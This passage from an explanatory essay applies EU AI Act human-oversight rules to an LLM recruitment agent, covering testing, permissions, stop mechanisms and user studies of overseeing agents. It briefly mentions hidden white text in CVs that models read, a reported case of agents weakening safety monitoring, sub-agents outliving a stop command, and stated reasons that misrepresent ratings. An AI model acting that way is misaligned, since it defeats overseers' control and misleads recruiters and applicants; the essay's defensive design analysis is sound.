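Because the model comes from another firm, a national market surveillance authority will normally supervise the assistant. If the model supplier launched its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office could supervise it instead. The AI Office has exclusive competence over systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and over systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This has applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*). A takeover that brought both firms into the same group could therefore move supervision to the AI Office, even if the product stayed the same.

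National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists these as products under Annex I, certain Annex III systems, and some uses in areas such as law enforcement, border management, finance and justice. A model supplier that wants to sell recruitment software should check the exact list before assuming that the EU will supervise it.

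The national authority examines the assistant, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If the national authority cannot get the model information it needs for an investigation, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75. Such a request is unlikely to give the software company the evidence it needed before the sale.

### Point (a): limits the company has to find for itself

The recruitment company did not choose the language model's training data, so unlike most providers of fixed scoring models, it does not know which people the data cover. The language model can also give the same application different ratings on different days, whereas a fixed scoring model always gives it the same score.

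The provider therefore has to test the complete assistant on the actual hiring task. It could take several hundred old applications for the jobs, languages and file formats it intends to support, and ask experienced recruiters to assess them independently. Punzi and colleagues suggest simulating different applicant profiles and removing individual details from a CV to see how the rating changes. They also ask about white text, which a recruiter cannot see on the page but the model can read. A simple precaution is to show the recruiter the text the assistant extracted from the file.

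The company should also run each application several times. Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and one applicant's long-run average is 3 points above another's. The difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the applicant with the lower average will get the higher rating in about 30% of comparisons. Averaging nine runs for each applicant reduces this to about 6%, at nine times the cost, but doesn't correct errors that recur in every run.

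One question for the provider is how to tell recruiters when two candidates' scores do not differ significantly. The assistant could show these candidates as tied, in random order, because a list numbered from 1 to 50 would suggest more precision than the scores have.

Updates can make all these test results obsolete. The company should "pin" the model by specifying an exact version instead of accepting whatever the supplier currently offers, and log the version used for each rating. Pinning only delays updates, because suppliers withdraw old versions.

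Before switching, the company should run both versions on the same applications and look at the cases that changed. Suppose the new version agrees with the expert recruiters as often as the old one, but changes its recommendation for 40 of 1,000 applicants. If 30 of those 40 have foreign diplomas and have lost a recommendation, the company would miss a serious problem by checking only the overall agreement rate. The company would also have to consider whether the new version is a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. The toolkit gives replacing a language model as an example of a change that might be a substantial modification.

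After the switch, the recruiter needs to know that the model has changed and what to look out for. The software should alert her if, for instance, the share of applicants it recommends for similar jobs suddenly doubles.

### Point (b): checking work that looks finished

While a fixed scoring model gives the recruiter a number, an agent gives her a finished shortlist and a long record of the steps behind it, which researchers call a trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people find errors in agents' work. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

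In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser, for three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right figure.

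The second study compared ways of summarising an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

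For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a version of the ordinary display for the rest. The numbers of judgements in the table are calculated from the published averages.

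| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants recognised no more wrong answers with the new interface, but those who were fooled felt more confident. The study had so few participants that the time saved could be due to chance. The researchers had also written the annotations by hand, and participants could search the web to check the answers. Recruiters with less time and automatically generated annotations might do worse.

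The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside fulfilled requirements contributed to the false confidence. A recruitment assistant that ticks off "degree", "experience" and "languages" would carry the same risk. The company could put unverified items first and prominently state any assumptions the assistant has made, such as treating an unexplained gap as unemployment. It could also show a few rejected applicants beside the shortlist, because a recruiter who sees only the ten proposed candidates cannot tell who was left out.

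People may behave differently in their own jobs than in an experiment. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about the agents that write code for them. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, and all had experience with agents. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

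Many relied on shortcuts when reviewing results. Some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output for anything odd and tended to trust the agent when they did not know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to too much material to manage. Others were stricter, and one developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects.

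The interviews suggest that a provider's design should not rely on recruiters reading whole traces, though they cannot show how many errors got through. Recruiters also have fewer ways to check the output than developers do, because no quick test shows whether an applicant would have done the job well. The company should therefore give its customers' recruiters old applications with planted errors, as in the mammogram case, and measure how many errors they find.

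### Point (c): reasons that may not explain the rating

A recruiter can ask what each number in a points-based score means. A language model's free text has no fixed scale, so "a solid candidate with some gaps" may describe an applicant it rates at 55 or at 75. If the recruiter asks for reasons, the model generates more text, which may be a plausible justification that has little to do with how the rating arose. The toolkit's questions for point (c) include whether the explanations come from a third party's model and, if so, how the provider deals with their possible unreliability.

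The company can replace much of the free text with a fixed form. For a nursing job, part of it might look like this:

| Requirement | Finding | Passage in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing licence | Met | "Registered nurse since 2016" |
| Experience of night shifts | Not found | None |
| Fluent German | Contradicted | "German: beginner" |

Ordinary software can check that each quoted passage appears in the application, and the recruiter can judge in seconds whether it supports the finding. Separating "not found" from "contradicted" matters because an applicant who never mentions night shifts may have worked them for years. Participants in the second agent study asked for the same distinction.

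The form makes individual facts easy to check, but it does not prove that those facts determined the rating. A stronger design would use the language model only to extract the findings and leave the rating to a scorecard like the ones banks use. The recruiter could then correct any finding the model got wrong. But the scorecard would ignore anything the form does not ask about, such as an unusual but relevant career.

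If the company lets the model produce the rating itself, it should test the stated reasons by changing the application so that they no longer apply. Suppose the assistant attributes a low rating to a lack of night-shift experience. If adding that experience changes nothing over repeated runs, but replacing a foreign-sounding name raises the rating by eight points, the stated reason is wrong and the company has found discrimination. Such tests work even with a closed model. With an open one, the company could also use methods that trace a result back to parts of the input, but the doubts about explanation tools from the credit-scoring case apply to these methods too.

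This also matters to rejected applicants, because an employer that passes on an invented reason has not given them the explanation that Article 86 requires.

### Point (d): actions in other people's software

A reviewer can ignore a score that nobody has used, but the assistant may already have emailed an applicant, offered her interview slot to somebody else and changed her status in the database. Deleting the score doesn't undo these actions, so the provider has to decide in advance which actions the assistant may take on its own.

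| Action | Permission | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read applications for one vacancy | Automatic, until the vacancy closes | End access and delete the notes |
| Change the proposed order | Automatic, until the recruiter confirms the list | Restore the earlier order |
| Offer an interview from a list of free slots | Automatic for applicants on the confirmed list | Rebook and apologise |
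| Send a rejection | Recruiter approves each one | Send a correction, perhaps too late |
| Contact an applicant's present employer | Never | Cannot be undone |

The approval screen should show the exact message and recipient, and the software should send only what the recruiter approved. If the assistant changes a word afterwards, the approval should lapse. The recruiter also needs more choices than yes and no. Several participants in the first agent study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission. A recruiter might similarly want to keep an applicant in reserve or ask for a missing certificate.

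If the assistant proposes 300 rejections a day and each takes two minutes to review, the recruiter faces ten hours of work and will start approving them without reading. The software could limit her queue to 90 a day, or three hours of work. Most applicants would lose little by waiting a few more days, and the employer would know from any backlog that it needs more staff or should have people handle some applications from the start.

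Permissions should also be easy to withdraw. The assistant could have its own account in the employer's email and database, with separate rights for reading, drafting and sending. A recruiter who notices strange messages could then stop the assistant from sending any more while still letting it read applications. If it used her account, she would have to lock herself out to stop it, and it would be hard to tell from the log which of them had written a message.

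Separate software has to enforce these limits, as recital 73 suggests. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a strong reason to put constraints where the model cannot change them.

Punzi and colleagues also raise the possibility, for point (d), that the system declines to give an output when it is too uncertain. If an application is in a language the company never tested, the assistant could pass the file to the recruiter without a rating. The company would have to base the decision to withhold a rating on checks such as the detected language or disagreement between runs, since a model's self-reported confidence may be unreliable.

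### Point (e): stopping everything the assistant has started

A fixed scoring model stops when the software stops calling it. An agent, however, may have handed parts of its task to sub-agents and queued messages for later. Closing the main window may leave the sub-agents running and the messages in the queue.

Suppose the assistant has started eight sub-agents, each sending two interview invitations a minute. The recruiter notices that the invitations have the wrong date and presses "stop". If this ends only the main program and the sub-agents keep their access for another ten minutes, they can still send 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 wrong invitations.

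To prevent this, the company could route every outgoing action through one gateway. Each task would carry the number of the job that started it, and the gateway would check that the job still had permission before allowing each action. Pressing "stop" would cancel permission for the job and everything that came from it, including queued emails and tasks handed to outside services. Once an outside service has accepted a task, cancelling it requires a separate command to that service. If the service has no such command, the assistant should not be able to schedule anything there.

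The halt must also leave applicants in an acceptable position. Confirmed interviews should stay in the calendar, new applications should keep arriving, and no deadline should expire just because the assistant is off. One of the toolkit's questions is what happens to cases already processed when a malfunction halts the system. The software could list every applicant whose rating or message came from the faulty job, so that a recruiter can check them.

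The recruiter also needs a way to restart a job after stopping it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent mid-task did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and begin again. The company should therefore save a checked version of the work at regular intervals, for example after the recruiter confirms the shortlist. She could then discard the faulty work and start a new job from that point, without resending invitations to people who had already received correct ones.

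### Whether people can oversee agents at all

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14(4) suits agents. They think it presupposes control that is difficult to establish in practice. People would have to understand what an agent is doing while it acts and have the technical means to halt or reverse its actions. But agents can work faster than people can follow, sometimes together with other agents, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions.

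They also question the usual remedies. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody foresaw them, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. A rollback is impossible after an irreversible action because there is no safe state to return to. Even where close supervision is possible, it may cost so much that there is little point in using an agent. Finally, the system's provider needs detailed knowledge of the model, which the model's supplier does not have to share.

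These objections are strongest against an agent that can use any software for any purpose. The recruitment assistant can take only a few actions, so the company does not have to foresee every situation to know that a rejection needs approval. A manual stop button doesn't need a predefined trigger either, although somebody still has to notice the fault. The objection about time remains, because every approval reduces the time the assistant saves.

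Article 14 does not exempt agents. If a company cannot make a version of its assistant controllable enough, it is presumably not allowed to sell that version for recruitment. The difficulty Gardhouse and her co-authors describe is therefore partly a reason to build narrower agents.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a different reply. They agree that watching each action would defeat the purpose of an agent, and that looking only at overall results may reveal harm too late. They propose that people exercise much of their oversight before the agent acts, by setting out what it should pursue and what limits apply. Afterwards they inspect what it did and revise these terms for the next round. This "normative agenda" has four kinds of content, which for the recruitment assistant might include:

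| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Propose ten applicants for the nursing vacancy |
| Limits on authority | Use only the application; send no rejection without approval |
| Considerations | Do not count a break for childcare against anyone |
| Reasons to call a person | Untested language, conflicting ratings, or an unusual pattern of rejections |

The last row sets out when the assistant must hand a case back, which connects the advance plan with live oversight. Inspection afterwards can also reveal patterns that people miss when they approve cases one at a time, as with the welfare official. In one of the paper's examples, a digital secretary declines meetings for a research leader. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision, which the research leader would never have wanted.

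Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 and connect it to points (a), (c), (d) and (e). This is convincing as long as the plan supplements the live controls, as they present it. A plan alone would not satisfy point (d), since the recruiter must be able to override the assistant "in any particular situation", including one nobody anticipated. The Act also places the design duty on the provider, while Baum and colleagues generally assume that the deployer exercises this kind of oversight. The software company would therefore have to build the form for the plan, supply sensible defaults and enforce the limits, and the employer would fill in the details for each vacancy.

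The plan can fail if the employer forgets an important limit, the software translates it badly, the assistant does not follow it, or nobody inspects the results. Baum and his co-authors also acknowledge that documented plans and regular reviews can create an illusion of control. The developers' habit of treating a good plan as proof of good work suggests that this danger, a kind of over-reliance covered by point (b), is real.

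The company can test whether recruiters notice errors by giving them a plan with a deliberate gap, such as one that lets the assistant search applicants' social media accounts, and counting how many notice it before they approve the plan. It could then show them a trace in which the assistant departs from a sound plan. If most recruiters find the first error but miss the second, better planning screens will not be enough, and separate software has to block such departures.
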